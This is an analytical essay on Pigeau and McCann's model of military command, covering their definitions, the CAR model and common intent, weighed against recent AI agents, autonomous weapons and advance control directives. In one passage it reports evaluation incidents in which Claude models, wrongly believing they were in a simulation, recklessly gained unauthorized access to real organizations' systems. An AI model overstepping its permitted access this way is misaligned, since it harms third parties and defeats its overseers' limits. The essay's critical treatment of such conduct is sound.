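When Pigeau and McCann give their definitions, they repeat two of the claims in terms of degree, saying that only humans have as much creativity and purposefulness as missions require. A machine that has too little of either one year might have enough a few years later. They don't repeat the claim about responsibility there, and their definition of command doesn't mention responsibility, although they later make it one of the dimensions of command capability.

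### A definition, a prediction or a rule

Suppose the software that schedules the captain's convoys learns of the landslide, finds mule owners in a district register and drafts a contract to hire their animals. If "only humans command" is a definition, the software has not commanded, because command is an expression of human will. No experiment could disprove the claim, since it would be true whatever the software did, so we can only ask whether the definition is useful.

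If the claim is a prediction, it means that machines cannot handle surprises like this one well enough. Software that handled them as well as good captains do would refute it. If the claim is a rule, it means that the software should not send the contract without the captain's approval, however good the contract is. In deciding whether to keep that rule, an army has to consider both what machines can do and who would answer for a mistake.

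Pigeau and McCann's wording supports all of these readings. They say their definition embodies the assumption, but they also back it with claims about what people are like. Their demand that every technology and procedure support this axiom is an instruction to designers. They also warn armed forces to think carefully before giving automated systems the power to make fast attack and defence decisions. A warning against something impossible by definition would be unnecessary, so here they seem to have a rule in mind.

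An army could keep the rule after the prediction failed, just as a country could still require human judges even if software gave better verdicts. An army could also break the rule while the prediction was still true, by putting an incompetent machine in charge.

### Creativity and the Navier–Stokes proof

The prediction about flexible thinking seemed likely to hold in 2002. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. These solutions can be compared with MacKinnon's three criteria for creativity, which are originality, adaptiveness and realization.

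One of the problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. On 8 September 2026 the American company OpenAI published a proof that they do. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof was found by a group of about 10,000 AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue an assigned goal over many steps. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

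The result was new to all of mathematics, a much higher standard of originality than the captain's mules have to meet. The method was less original. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* explains that the proof relies on smooth forcing, in which a gentle outside force pushes the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed this approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic were already applying it to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

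OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It is therefore uncertain how much the agents owed to other people's ideas. But the agents' result on the Euler equations differed from the pair's because it used no outside force. Even if the agents did borrow ideas, that would not disqualify their result, just as borrowing doesn't disqualify the captain's mule plan.

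The proof is adaptive in the sense that it solves the problem as worded in 2000 by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution. The official wording includes a version with a smooth outside force, which the agents settled. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Military orders have loopholes too. A captain ordered to keep the mountain road open could do so by turning away every truck that might block it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

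Realization is the easiest criterion for a proof to meet. The agents developed their idea into a complete argument, and the computer check confirmed it. The captain, by contrast, has to find the mules, load them and get them past the slide, possibly under fire. Unlike a proof, the captain's solution can also stop working later if the enemy learns about the mule track.

The agents' work was therefore creative by the 1962 definition that Pigeau and McCann adopted. Their claim that only humans have the creativity needed to solve "intractable problems" has turned out to be false as a general prediction, though a narrower prediction about military problems could still be right.

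People played a large part in the Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made it look promising. They also passed useful ideas between groups, which the researcher Dan Roberts compares to a bumblebee's cross-pollination in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

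In the model's terms, the researchers did much of the commanding, because they started the work, redirected it and changed how it was organized, while the agents produced most of the mathematics. This doesn't prove that the work needed people, since software already did part of the coordination when the researchers used Codex, an AI coding tool, to combine the best ideas from each group.

### From proofs to plans

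The Navier–Stokes agents did only one of the three creative jobs that Pigeau and McCann identify in formal planning. They devised the approaches, but people started the search, and the criteria for judging a solution came from the official problem statement and the rules of logic. The proof is therefore good evidence that machines can devise solutions, but weak evidence that they can choose criteria. When a staff has to weigh delivered aid against drivers' lives, no program can check its answer.

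Plans also have to make sense to the people who carry them out, and AI can produce work that people struggle to understand. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. An attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge calls it an "unreadable travesty of slop" in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians also complained that they weren't learning much from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026).

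The 1962 definition of creativity doesn't require anyone to understand the solution. But a lieutenant who doesn't understand why a plan should work will have trouble adapting it when it stops working. Most military plans are far shorter than these proofs, so the problem may be less severe, but even a short plan can depend on reasons nobody has explained.

In the Canadian Forces College paper *The Challenges Created by Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, Bailey (2017) predicts that AI tools will recommend courses of action in seconds where planning teams need hours. Commanders would then have to find out how a tool reached its recommendation, what it emphasized and what it left out. Bailey also expects people to become the weak link because they react too slowly for cyber attacks and weapons that strike at the speed of light. He quotes another writer's view that machine command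 is then "merely a software tweak" away.

This argument mistakenly equates speed with command. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles follows procedures that somebody laid down, which counts as control in the model, however fast the gun fires. What counts as fast also depends on the task. The 88 hours the Navier–Stokes agents took was very short compared with 90 years of human effort, but would be a long time in a firefight.

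A fair test of the prediction could copy Shattuck's experiment with company commanders. Officers and AI systems would receive the same battalion order and the same incomplete reports, and face an opponent who reacts to what they do. The situation would then change, and judges would assess whether each decision stayed within the battalion commander's intent, without knowing who had made it. The judges would need clear instructions not to favour decisions like their own, as Shattuck's battalion commanders may have done. They would also have to look at each system's worst decisions, because a system that does well on average can still occasionally make a disastrous decision.

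### Whether an assigned goal can be one's own

AI agents now clearly show part of will, or "diligent purposefulness". They keep working towards a goal for days and try new approaches when old ones fail. Sometimes they persist too much. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. A fourth case came to light in September.

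In a later assessment of the four cases, Anthropic explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The company concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This behaviour closely fits General Crabbe's description of will.

Such incidents are rare. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four. But the company was looking for unauthorized access, so the search does not show how often agents persist in less harmful ways.

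But will also includes arriving at one's own decision, and people had assigned these agents their goals. An assigned goal alone can't disqualify them, since the colonel also assigned the captain's mission and left the captain to work out the method. The agents made many decisions about method too.

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a 2026 philosophy manuscript, makes a deeper objection. It draws on Descartes and the linguist Noam Chomsky to distinguish productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to generate new structures from rules, and creativity here means using that ability appropriately without any fixed tie to a stimulus. People can say almost anything in a given situation, or nothing, and still make sense. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and most agents, produces output when it receives input, so in the manuscript's terms it is impelled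 to act but not inclined to.

The manuscript extends the argument to AI agents, whose actions trace back to what somebody asked for or to data from their surroundings, however many steps they take. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where people registered the agents and directed their posts, and the platform periodically prompted the agents to take part. The manuscript also classes an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as productivity, because the output still depended on the input.

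This argument relies on nobody being able to identify a stimulus that determines what a person will say. One objection is that the causes may be too complicated to find. The paper replies that pointing to complicated inner states doesn't explain how people speak appropriately. That may be true, but the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that there are no causes. Military examples make the contrast harder to see, because a captain who responds to a landslide is also responding to an obvious stimulus.

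The manuscript also accepts that stimulus-bound machines may be extremely useful and may change society. So even if the manuscript is right about will, an army could not conclude that a machine would plan badly. The argument supports the definition of command much more than it supports the prediction.

A more practical test is whether an agent can reconsider its assignment. If the captain discovers that the aid trucks are carrying weapons, the captain should stop them and call the colonel, even though the order was to keep the road open. The models in Anthropic's tests had evidence that they were attacking real organizations, which should have been a reason to stop. They found inventive ways to carry out the task but did not reconsider it. Soldiers have made the same mistake, and four cases cannot show that machines are unable to do better.

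Bailey also points out that machines, unlike human subordinates, don't need a commander to motivate them, and concludes that programming replaces the expression of will in command. But Bailey confuses the commander's will with that of the subordinates. A commander of obedient machines still has to decide what to do with them and persist when the plan goes badly.

Obedience is also poor evidence of will. The car workers showed by working to rule that they could choose whether to give their good will. A machine that never withholds effort is more reliable than any workforce, but we can infer little from its effort about whether it has a purpose of its own.

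### The case for keeping the rule

The better arguments for human command now hold that a mission needs someone who can judge whether its purpose still makes sense, who intends the result, and whom others can hold to account for it. These arguments no longer depend on people being cleverer than machines. Better mathematical ability would not by itself let a machine meet any of these requirements.

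International law already relies on such a person. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, which Bailey summarizes, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes, had the power to prevent or punish them, and failed to do so. The threat of punishment gives commanders a reason to be attentive. A legislature could make a manufacturer pay for harm its software causes, as companies already do for other harm. That would compensate the victims, but it would not put anyone in the commander's position.

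A rule that favours people must also account for human misconduct. Bailey recounts a dispute about autonomous weapons between the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the ethicist Ryan Tonkens. Arkin argues that robots would behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear, rage or desire for revenge. He cites a US Surgeon General's report on the Iraq war, in which soldiers admitted mistreating civilians and many approved of torture.

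Tonkens replies that atrocities also result from vague missions, flawed rules of engagement and corrupt command, which robots would not correct. Robots would also be incapable of the compassion and restraint that people sometimes show in war. Both arguments are relevant to the claim that only humans have the necessary drive, though neither is directly about commanders. The emotions that make a captain search all night for mules can also make a captain want revenge, so human drive is a reason for human command only if something restrains it.

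Competition may push armed forces to abandon the rule that only humans command, even if they still think it right. Bailey warns that if one side removes people from its decisions, the others will have to follow or become obsolete. But the warning holds only if removing people would make a side fight better, and deciding faster helps only if the decisions are good enough.

### What the word "human" does

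None of this evidence can refute the definition, because the definition includes the word "human", which is also its main weakness. Pigeau and McCann assumed that only humans command, wrote that assumption into their definition, and then presented it as an implication of the definition. This settles the question by choice of words, though it is not the same circularity they criticized in NATO's glossary. If a dictionary defined a pilot as a human who flies an aircraft, an autopilot could never be a pilot, but it would still fly the aircraft, and engineers would still need a word for what it was doing.

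The model has no word for some of what machines can now do. Suppose a convoy's software invents a new procedure after a landslide and starts using it. In the model, inventing a procedure is command, not control, but the software cannot command because it isn't human.

The two scientists could reply that an axiom needs no proof and is justified by its consequences. Theirs leads designers to ask the useful question of how a new system will help people command. But evidence can't support an axiom that it could never refute. If the claim is only an axiom, human inventiveness and drive may be reasons to like it, but they don't show that it is true.

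If the word "human" were removed from the definition, command would be the creative expression of will necessary to accomplish the mission. Researchers could then judge a captain and a program by the same standards of creativity and will. Current AI agents would do well on creativity and persistence, but it is less clear how well they would do on making their own decisions. The model would also no longer guarantee that machines stay subordinate to people, because control would still serve command, but a machine could be in command.

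Without the word "human", the definition would include nothing about who answers for the result. Creativity and will don't include accountability, and only "human" hinted at it, because courts can try people and armies can punish them. A force that dropped the word but still wanted someone to be accountable would have to add that to the definition, for example by requiring that whoever commands can stand trial for what follows. That would exclude today's machines for a stated reason, but it would also bring back some of the legal authority that the Canadian definition left out.

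## Competency, authority and responsibility

Pigeau and McCann left accountability out of their definition of command but included it in the CAR model, their account of what makes a person capable of commanding. They needed the model because, if every member of a force can command, something else must distinguish a general from a raw recruit. It describes command capability in three dimensions: competency, authority and responsibility.

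These dimensions roughly match the parts of the definition. Competency includes the creativity to find a solution. Authority provides the resources and freedom to try it, giving human will the opportunity it requires. Responsibility provides the motivation.

### Four kinds of competency

Competency means skills and abilities, which may be physical, intellectual, emotional or interpersonal. The captain guarding the mountain road needs all four on the day of the landslide. Climbing up to inspect the damage after a sleepless night takes physical competency, which includes health, endurance and coordination as well as strength. Working out whether mules could get past takes intellectual competency. If the slide has killed a driver, the captain needs emotional competency to cope with grief and guilt, and to accept that the next decision may also lead to deaths. The captain also needs interpersonal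 competency to persuade tired soldiers to unload the trucks, bargain with the mule owners and explain the delay to the colonel.

Pigeau and McCann say that armed forces test recruits' physical and intellectual abilities and keep developing them, but put much less effort into emotional and interpersonal skills, which they consider equally important. They cite research on psychological hardiness, including a study of war-related stress in army reservists. This research is a good reason for armed forces to care about emotional competency, but it can't show that each kind of competency matters equally. The right balance probably depends on the job, since a staff planner needs much less physical endurance than a patrol leader.

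### Legal and personal authority

A person's authority depends on how far they may act, over whom, and with what resources. Governments grant legal authority through laws and regulations. This authority lets commanders enforce obedience and knowingly send people into danger, powers well beyond those of any company.

Peers and subordinates informally grant personal authority to someone whose experience, character and example they respect. The American general Matthew Ridgway thought soldiers' spirits rose when they saw their commander putting up with the same snow, sleet and mud. Pigeau and McCann believe that professional ability earns a person some of this authority, but that integrity, values and courage are a more lasting basis for it.

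Small Wars Journal's *Commandership* describes authority more narrowly, as power that a senior commander delegates to a junior one, and warns that command without it often leads to ill-disciplined troops. A captain with only this delegated power can order soldiers to load mules, but they may do no more than the order requires. Pigeau and McCann call such command limited and rigid. Command that rests almost entirely on personal authority, as in a guerrilla group, can be flexible but also arbitrary.

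A researcher would learn more by scoring legal and personal authority separately than by combining them on a single scale. Suppose a newly appointed officer scores 10 out of 10 for legal authority and 0 for personal authority, while a guerrilla leader scores the reverse. Both average 5, but their followers would behave quite differently.

### Accepting responsibility

In the CAR model, responsibility is the degree to which a person accepts the legal and moral liability that comes with command. One part of it, extrinsic responsibility, is a commander's willingness to answer to the superiors who gave them legal authority and to the followers who gave them personal authority.

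Extrinsic responsibility differs from accountability because it requires a person to accept their duties. If a colonel gives a captain a written list of duties, a court can later punish the captain for neglecting them, even if the captain never accepted them.

Intrinsic responsibility is the obligation a person feels towards the mission without anyone imposing it. Pigeau and McCann associate it with honour, loyalty and duty, and consider it the most fundamental part of command capability because all motivation and effort come from it. They expect it to depend partly on whether soldiers are volunteers or conscripts, whether civilians support the armed forces, and whether the force lives up to its members' values.

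A strong sense of obligation can also make a person more dangerous. A fanatic may be wholly devoted to a mission but refuse to answer to anyone for how they carry it out. If scored 10 out of 10 for intrinsic responsibility and 0 for extrinsic, the fanatic would average 5 and look moderately responsible. A force can't safely make up for a lack of one with more of the other, because intrinsic responsibility drives people and extrinsic responsibility restrains them.

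### When authority and responsibility don't match

Pigeau and McCann first hold competency constant and compare authority with responsibility. Dividing each scale into high and low gives four outcomes.

| | Low responsibility | High responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | Dangerous command | Maximal balanced command |
| Low authority | Minimal balanced command | Ineffectual command |

A military force wants maximal balanced command from its generals, who have great power and accept the liability that comes with it. Minimal balanced command suits a recruit, who can change little and has little to answer for.

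In ineffectual command, a person accepts high responsibility but lacks the authority to act on it. Pigeau and McCann give the example of Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeeping force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. In January 1994 he told UN headquarters that he planned to seize hidden weapons, and headquarters forbade it. After the killing began in April, the Security Council voted to cut his force to about 270 people. Pigeau and McCann credit him with extremely high intrinsic responsibility, which more authority would have let him use. They add that a commander in this position can feel responsible for a failure he had no power to prevent, and comes under tremendous psychological pressure.

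Dangerous command is the opposite mismatch, in which a person has great authority but does not accept responsibility for using it properly. Pigeau and McCann's examples include Hitler and the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians in 1968. Nations try to prevent such abuses by threatening punishment.

The two scientists also claim that only responsibility can guarantee the safe use of military power. This is too strong. By their own account, military justice and the chain of command also restrain commanders, and a commander who feels no responsibility may still obey the rules to avoid prison. Responsible people also make mistakes, so even a force made up entirely of them could not guarantee that it would use its power safely.

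### The balanced command envelope

Competency determines how much authority and responsibility a person should have. A recruit with low competency should have little of either, since more would overwhelm the recruit and endanger others. A highly competent officer with too little of both is likely to become bored and dissatisfied. Pigeau and McCann quoted Colonel Mike Capstick, who observed that soldiers were older and better educated than those of the Second World War and expected the army to respect their experience. Pigeau and McCann warned that the Canadian Forces might lose such soldiers if it did not give them more authority.

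If competency, authority and responsibility are the axes of a graph, the good combinations form a diagonal band from low on all three to high on all three. This band is the balanced command envelope, and a force should try to keep its members inside it throughout their careers. Day explains that appointing someone who hasn't developed the competency for a post, or creating a post without the necessary authority, may lead to command failure.

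A small imbalance can be useful. A lieutenant who temporarily takes over the captain's job has more authority than their competency justifies, but may quickly learn enough to restore the balance. Pigeau and McCann object mainly to large mismatches.

They did not say exactly where the envelope lies. In an endnote, they call the shape of the relationship "an empirical question" and mention that it could be linear or curved. Two invented rules show why this matters:

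linear: authority = competency

curved: authority = competency² ÷ 10

An officer with a competency of 9 should have an authority of 9 under the linear rule and 8.1 under the curved one. But for an officer with a competency of 5, the linear rule gives 5, twice the 2.5 that the curved rule gives. The rules differ most for mid-career officers, the people a force most needs advice about.

Pigeau and McCann wrote in 2002 that they had begun collecting data to validate their work, but no published study appears to have tested the envelope. The nearest evidence covers only competency. In *A model of command, leadership and management competency*, Young and Dulewicz (2005) used questionnaires and performance appraisals to study 261 officers and ratings (sailors who are not officers) in the British Royal Navy. Such a study can show which personal qualities go with good appraisals. To test the envelope,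 researchers would also need to measure how much authority each person had and how much responsibility they accepted, then check whether people with mismatched scores did worse.

Applications of the model can't replace a test of it. *Mason Crabbe*, a Canadian Forces College paper, uses CAR to evaluate headquarters, which assumes the model is sound. The Dallaire case is also weak evidence, because everyone already knew how the mission ended. A fair test would score people before their missions, so that researchers couldn't see a failure and then decide the commander must have lacked authority.

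### The warning about automation

Pigeau and McCann used the square to criticize letting automated systems make fast attack and defence decisions, though they could see the appeal as technology became more sophisticated and the need for speed and accuracy more pressing. They expected that such a system would push command into the dangerous quadrant, because it would have authority but could not accept responsibility. They also thought the human commander might end up in the ineffectual quadrant, still having to accept responsibility for the system's actions but with less authority.

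Suppose an officer commands the missiles that defend an airbase. At first, software tracks approaching aircraft and recommends targets, but the officer approves every launch. Headquarters then authorizes the software to fire without the officer's approval at anything it identifies as an incoming missile. These scores out of ten are invented.

| | Competency | Authority | Responsibility | Outcome |
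|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander before delegation | 8 | 8 | 8 | Balanced |
| Commander after delegation | 8 | 2 | 8 | Ineffectual |
| Software after delegation | 8 | 6 | 0 | Dangerous |

If the software shoots down an airliner, the commander must explain a launch they neither ordered nor had time to notice. The software had the power to prevent the deaths, but it cannot be held accountable for them. Making it more accurate would raise its competency and probably save lives, but its responsibility would still be zero.

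The warning that software could be a dangerous commander fits awkwardly with the model's claim that only humans command. Pigeau and McCann can avoid the contradiction by applying the label "dangerous" to the whole arrangement, in which a military force has separated the power to fire from the person who accepts responsibility for firing.

The word "dangerous" also means something different here. A person with power but no responsibility may abuse it out of ambition, hatred or indifference. The airbase software has none of these motives, but it might still kill people because of a bad sensor reading or a situation its designers didn't expect. A force would need different precautions against that than against a cruel officer.

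Pigeau and McCann also overlook a third possible result. They assume that the commander will keep accepting responsibility because superiors expect it. But by their definition, extrinsic responsibility depends on the person's willingness, and a commander with almost no say in the launches might reasonably refuse to answer for them. That would lower the commander's responsibility from 8 to perhaps 2, the same as the commander's authority. The commander would then count as balanced under the model, even though nobody accepted responsibility for the missiles. A force has to check the whole arrangement, as well as each person in it, to catch this problem.

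### Delegating to a captain and delegating to software

Commanders delegated authority long before they had computers. When the colonel gives the captain authority over the mountain road, the colonel remains responsible for it, but nobody would call the colonel ineffectual for this. If delegating to people is harmless, delegating to software would need some further feature to be dangerous.

When a colonel delegates to a captain, the captain accepts responsibility too. E-International Relations describes mission command as giving subordinates more responsibility and accountability along with more freedom, and a duty to act within the commander's intent without waiting for orders. The colonel might stay at 8 for both authority and responsibility while the captain goes to 6 for both, so the colonel has given the captain responsibility without losing any. When a force delegates to software, more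 decisions happen away from the commander, but no additional person accepts responsibility for them.

This matters most when something unexpected happens. If a school bus arrives at the checkpoint instead of an aid truck, the captain has a reason to stop and think, because they know they will have to explain the decision and live with it. Software may recognize the bus and hold fire, perhaps more reliably than a frightened sentry. But it will do so because of how people built and trained it, so the force depends on their foresight, without the captain's conscience as a further check.

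Under command responsibility, as Bailey explains it, a court charges a commander with failing in a duty, not with the subordinate's crime. The charge requires both a crime by the subordinate and some acquiescence by the commander. No court can convict software of a crime, so the doctrine is hard to apply when software kills civilians. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the software was criminal. The commander's duty to punish offenders also becomes meaningless, although a commander can withdraw faulty software.

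It is also harder to establish what the commander should have known. Bailey argues that a commander can't tell from a technical specification what a system is about to do, just as no one learns to supervise soldiers from a biology manual. Testing can help a commander estimate how often the system will make mistakes. If tests show that the airbase software misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000, a commander who lets it assess 5,000 of them should expect about five mistakes, but wouldn't know which aircraft they would involve.

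Bailey connects this to normal accidents theory, which holds that complex systems will sometimes fail through a series of small errors, even when no person or part fails badly. He worries that war crimes could then be seen as normal. But an accident that nobody intended or recklessly risked would usually not be a war crime. It is harder to judge a commander who knew the error rate and used the system anyway. Whether that was reckless would depend on what the system was protecting and whether there was a safer alternative.

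### Limits and off switches

In the table, authority is a fixed quantity, so the commander loses 6 points when the software gains 6. Delegation to people doesn't work this way. The colonel can change the captain's orders or relieve the captain, and so still has authority over the road. The airbase commander might similarly keep the power to restrict the software or switch it off.

An off switch preserves the commander's authority only if there is time to use it. Suppose an object is approaching the base at 800 metres per second and the commander needs 20 seconds to check what it is. If the radar detects the object 24 kilometres away, the commander has 30 seconds before it arrives, which is enough time to check it and step in. If the radar detects it 8 kilometres away, the commander has the same legal power but only 10 seconds, too little time to check the object and use that power.

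Even when there is time to switch the software off, doing so may be a poor choice. If several missiles are approaching and the software controls the whole defence, stopping it to prevent one doubtful launch would leave the base exposed. A commander who could block a single launch would have more real authority than one who could only turn everything off.

The power to set limits is more useful at high speed because the commander can use it beforehand. They might forbid launches in an airline corridor, cap the number of missiles the software can fire, or allow automatic fire only after an attack has begun. Pigeau and McCann's definition of commanding includes deciding the conditions under which control starts and stops. By that standard, a commander who sets such limits is commanding, even if the software chooses when to launch each missile. An authority score of 6 would then be more reasonable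 than 2.

This considerably weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that delegation makes commanders ineffectual. The original score of 2 seems about right if the manufacturer or a distant headquarters sets the limits and the commander can only turn the system on, or if software filters the options so heavily that the commander has little real choice. The other half of the warning is unaffected, because good limits reduce the harm software can do but don't enable it to accept responsibility.

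### What Bailey adds

In his 2017 paper, Bailey applies CAR to autonomous systems, which he thinks will change intellectual competency most. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to understand what it can do and which value judgments its designers built into it. If nobody can adjust those judgments, the commander has to decide whether the weapon can act lawfully in that situation. Bailey cites a 2012 US Defense Department directive that requires commanders and operators to understand how such a system works and what its limits are.

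A commander may have to learn this repeatedly, because military systems often combine parts of different ages, and each generation may need to be used differently. Bailey also writes that weapons with machine learning evolve from experience, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. He concludes that future commanders will need specialized scientific knowledge, including knowledge of machine learning, and calls them "Scientist-commanders".

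In the table's terms, the airbase commander's competency might fall from 8 to 5 when the new software arrives, because the job now requires something the commander never learned. The 2002 warning concerned only authority and responsibility, so Bailey identifies another way automation can push a commander out of the envelope.

But his remedy is probably too demanding. A general who can't perform surgery can still command a field hospital, provided they know what the surgeons can do and when to take their advice. Similarly, a commander of autonomous weapons needs to know when the weapons fail and which specialist to ask. An army can also stop a system from learning after testing, so that the system it uses is the one it tested, although that system might still behave unexpectedly in a new situation.

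Bailey's most original point is that a commander has legal authority over machines but no personal authority, because machines can't respect a commander as soldiers can. Ridgway could raise his soldiers' spirits by standing in the sleet with them, but this would have no effect on drones.

Bailey concludes that the commander lacks the full range of authority and is therefore ineffectual. He attributes this argument to Pigeau and McCann, but their reason was that the system had taken over some of the commander's authority. His version is also less convincing, because he himself says that machines don't need motivation and that programming gives the commander complete authority over them. If so, lacking personal authority doesn't make the commander less effective.

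The loss matters more because it removes a restraint on commanders. Bailey points out that commanders who need their subordinates' support have to earn it by showing good values, ethics and bravery. In the CAR model, personal authority also makes commanders accountable to their followers, who expect them not to abuse their trust. Machines have no such expectations. An officer planning a massacre has to worry that soldiers will refuse, complain or testify, but would not have this worry with obedient weapons. The technicians, staff and superiors around the officer could still object, so the restraint would disappear completely only if the officer needed none of them.

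Bailey also argues that nothing internal or external would moderate an AI commander's use of force. Such a commander would lack conscience and fear of punishment, but technical limits are also an external restraint, since a weapon with four missiles can't fire a fifth. These limits, however, work only in situations that somebody anticipated. Bailey therefore wants a formal framework that would guide commanders in using autonomous systems and give courts a standard for judging them.

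### Deciding before the battle

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a document that could be part of such a framework. The paper does not discuss the CAR model, but its proposal addresses the same problem of how a commander can remain responsible for actions that happen too fast to supervise. The proposal also covers machines that act too slowly to hold anyone's attention, such as a vessel crossing the deep ocean for weeks, and swarms with too many members for one person to follow.

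The advance control directive is based on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would similarly state beforehand what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can intervene.

For the airbase, the commander would first work with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would run simulated attacks slowly enough for people to examine each decision, whereas for the ocean vessel they would speed the simulation up. The commander would then sign a directive describing the system, its operating conditions and permitted missions, and the risks the commander accepts. The directive would also record who is responsible for what, including which behaviour the manufacturer designed and which the commander authorized. During an attack, the software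 would compare the situation with the scenarios in the directive and act within its limits. Afterwards, investigators could use the software's records to check whether it had stayed within those limits.

A directive also has to cover failures to act. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. The captain of a crewed ship could decide this at the time, but the commander of the autonomous vessel has to anticipate the question before the vessel leaves.

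In CAR terms, the directive returns some authority to the commander by moving the decision to a time when the commander can still make it. It also gives the commander something specific to accept responsibility for. The software's responsibility stays at 0, but the directive links the software's actions to a named person, which Devitt considers essential in war. Under legislation that Australia was considering, a company would be liable for accidents while its software was driving a car. Devitt thinks military force needs a closer link to particular people because it is political and other countries have to be able to judge whether it is legitimate.

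The commander's signature alone would not create that link. For Devitt, moral responsibility requires a free decision, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. People who no longer meet these conditions because a complex system has reduced their role are "cooked" apples, who take the blame for decisions they didn't really make. Pigeau and McCann expected the airbase commander to remain responsible with too little authority. Devitt would say that, below some level of authority, the commander isn't morally responsible at all, whatever the regulations say. Devitt's judgment seems fairer, but it leaves the force with nobody to hold responsible unless it looks to whoever higher up decided to use the system in that way.

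A commander who prepares directives would still need the courage to accept responsibility, but would have less need for physical courage or the energy to keep going under fire. Devitt puts more weight on patience with detail, openness to other people's expertise, reasoning about probabilities, and persistence through many hours of simulations. These competencies are mostly intellectual and interpersonal, so an army that promoted people for their performance in battle might choose the wrong commanders.

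The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt reports ample evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have been of some use, for example to patients with dementia. Illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed, and the right decision can change quickly with the patient's condition. Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike patients, won't change their minds and that a force can restrict them to a few functions. But the force can't control what the enemy does. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence, but the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. A directive that allowed the system to fire at 95 per cent confidence would permit this mistake.

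Directives therefore suit narrow tasks in fairly predictable places, and Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. For wider tasks, much depends on the conditions under which the commander signed the directive. In medicine, misleading or insufficient information undermines a patient's directive, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. An officer who receives a finished directive the night before deployment, and can neither change it nor refuse to sign it, gains almost no authority from it.

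## Common intent between commanders, subordinates and machines

A colonel's captains may all have the competency, authority and responsibility their posts require and still pursue conflicting aims. Pigeau and McCann address this problem by defining command and control (C2) as a single activity, "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". The definition appears in "Establishing Common Intent", a chapter of English's *The Operational Art* (2006), and they date the wording to 1996.

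*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, still defines C2 as exercising authority over assigned forces and lawfully directing them. A colonel meets that definition by issuing a lawful order. Under Pigeau and McCann's definition, the colonel must also make sure the captains understand the order well enough to act on it together.

Pigeau and McCann use "coordinated action" to mean arranging resources and effort in time and space so that the effects fit together. A force can achieve this through explicit control, such as plans and procedures, or by letting people coordinate themselves, as children do in a game of street hockey. Termites coordinate without knowing the larger purpose, but this ability took millions of years to evolve, with countless failures along the way. Pigeau and McCann conclude that armed forces need both methods,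 and they offer common intent as a way to decide on the mixture.

### What an order leaves unsaid

In the Canadian model, intent is an aim and everything it implies. Explicit intent is the part a commander states, in orders or in answers to questions. Implicit intent is the part the commander leaves unstated to save time and assumes others understand.

The colonel might order the captain to keep the mountain road open to aid convoys for ten days, search every truck and report each evening. The colonel wouldn't add that the aid should reach the people at the far end, that the soldiers shouldn't take food from the villages they pass, or that saving an hour isn't worth a soldier's life. There are too many expectations like these for any colonel to write down or any captain to have time to read.

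After the landslide, the captain cannot carry out the order as written and has to infer why the colonel wanted the road open. If the colonel only wanted to deliver aid, mules can carry it. If the colonel also needed the road for an evacuation later in the week, the captain should have the soldiers clear the rock. The captain might work this out from a remark the colonel made at dinner, from how the colonel handled an earlier operation, or from a general sense of what an aid mission is for.

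People draw implicit intent from three layers of expectations, according to a 2000 chapter by Pigeau and McCann that Day summarizes. The personal layer comes from a person's own style and experience. Beneath it is a military layer of training, doctrine, tradition and ethos, and beneath that is a cultural layer of social values and norms. Pigeau and McCann draw this as an iceberg with explicit intent at the tip. They say the deeper layers have more influence and expect them to be harder to change. When layers conflict, as when an order goes against a soldier's upbringing, the soldier comes under stress.

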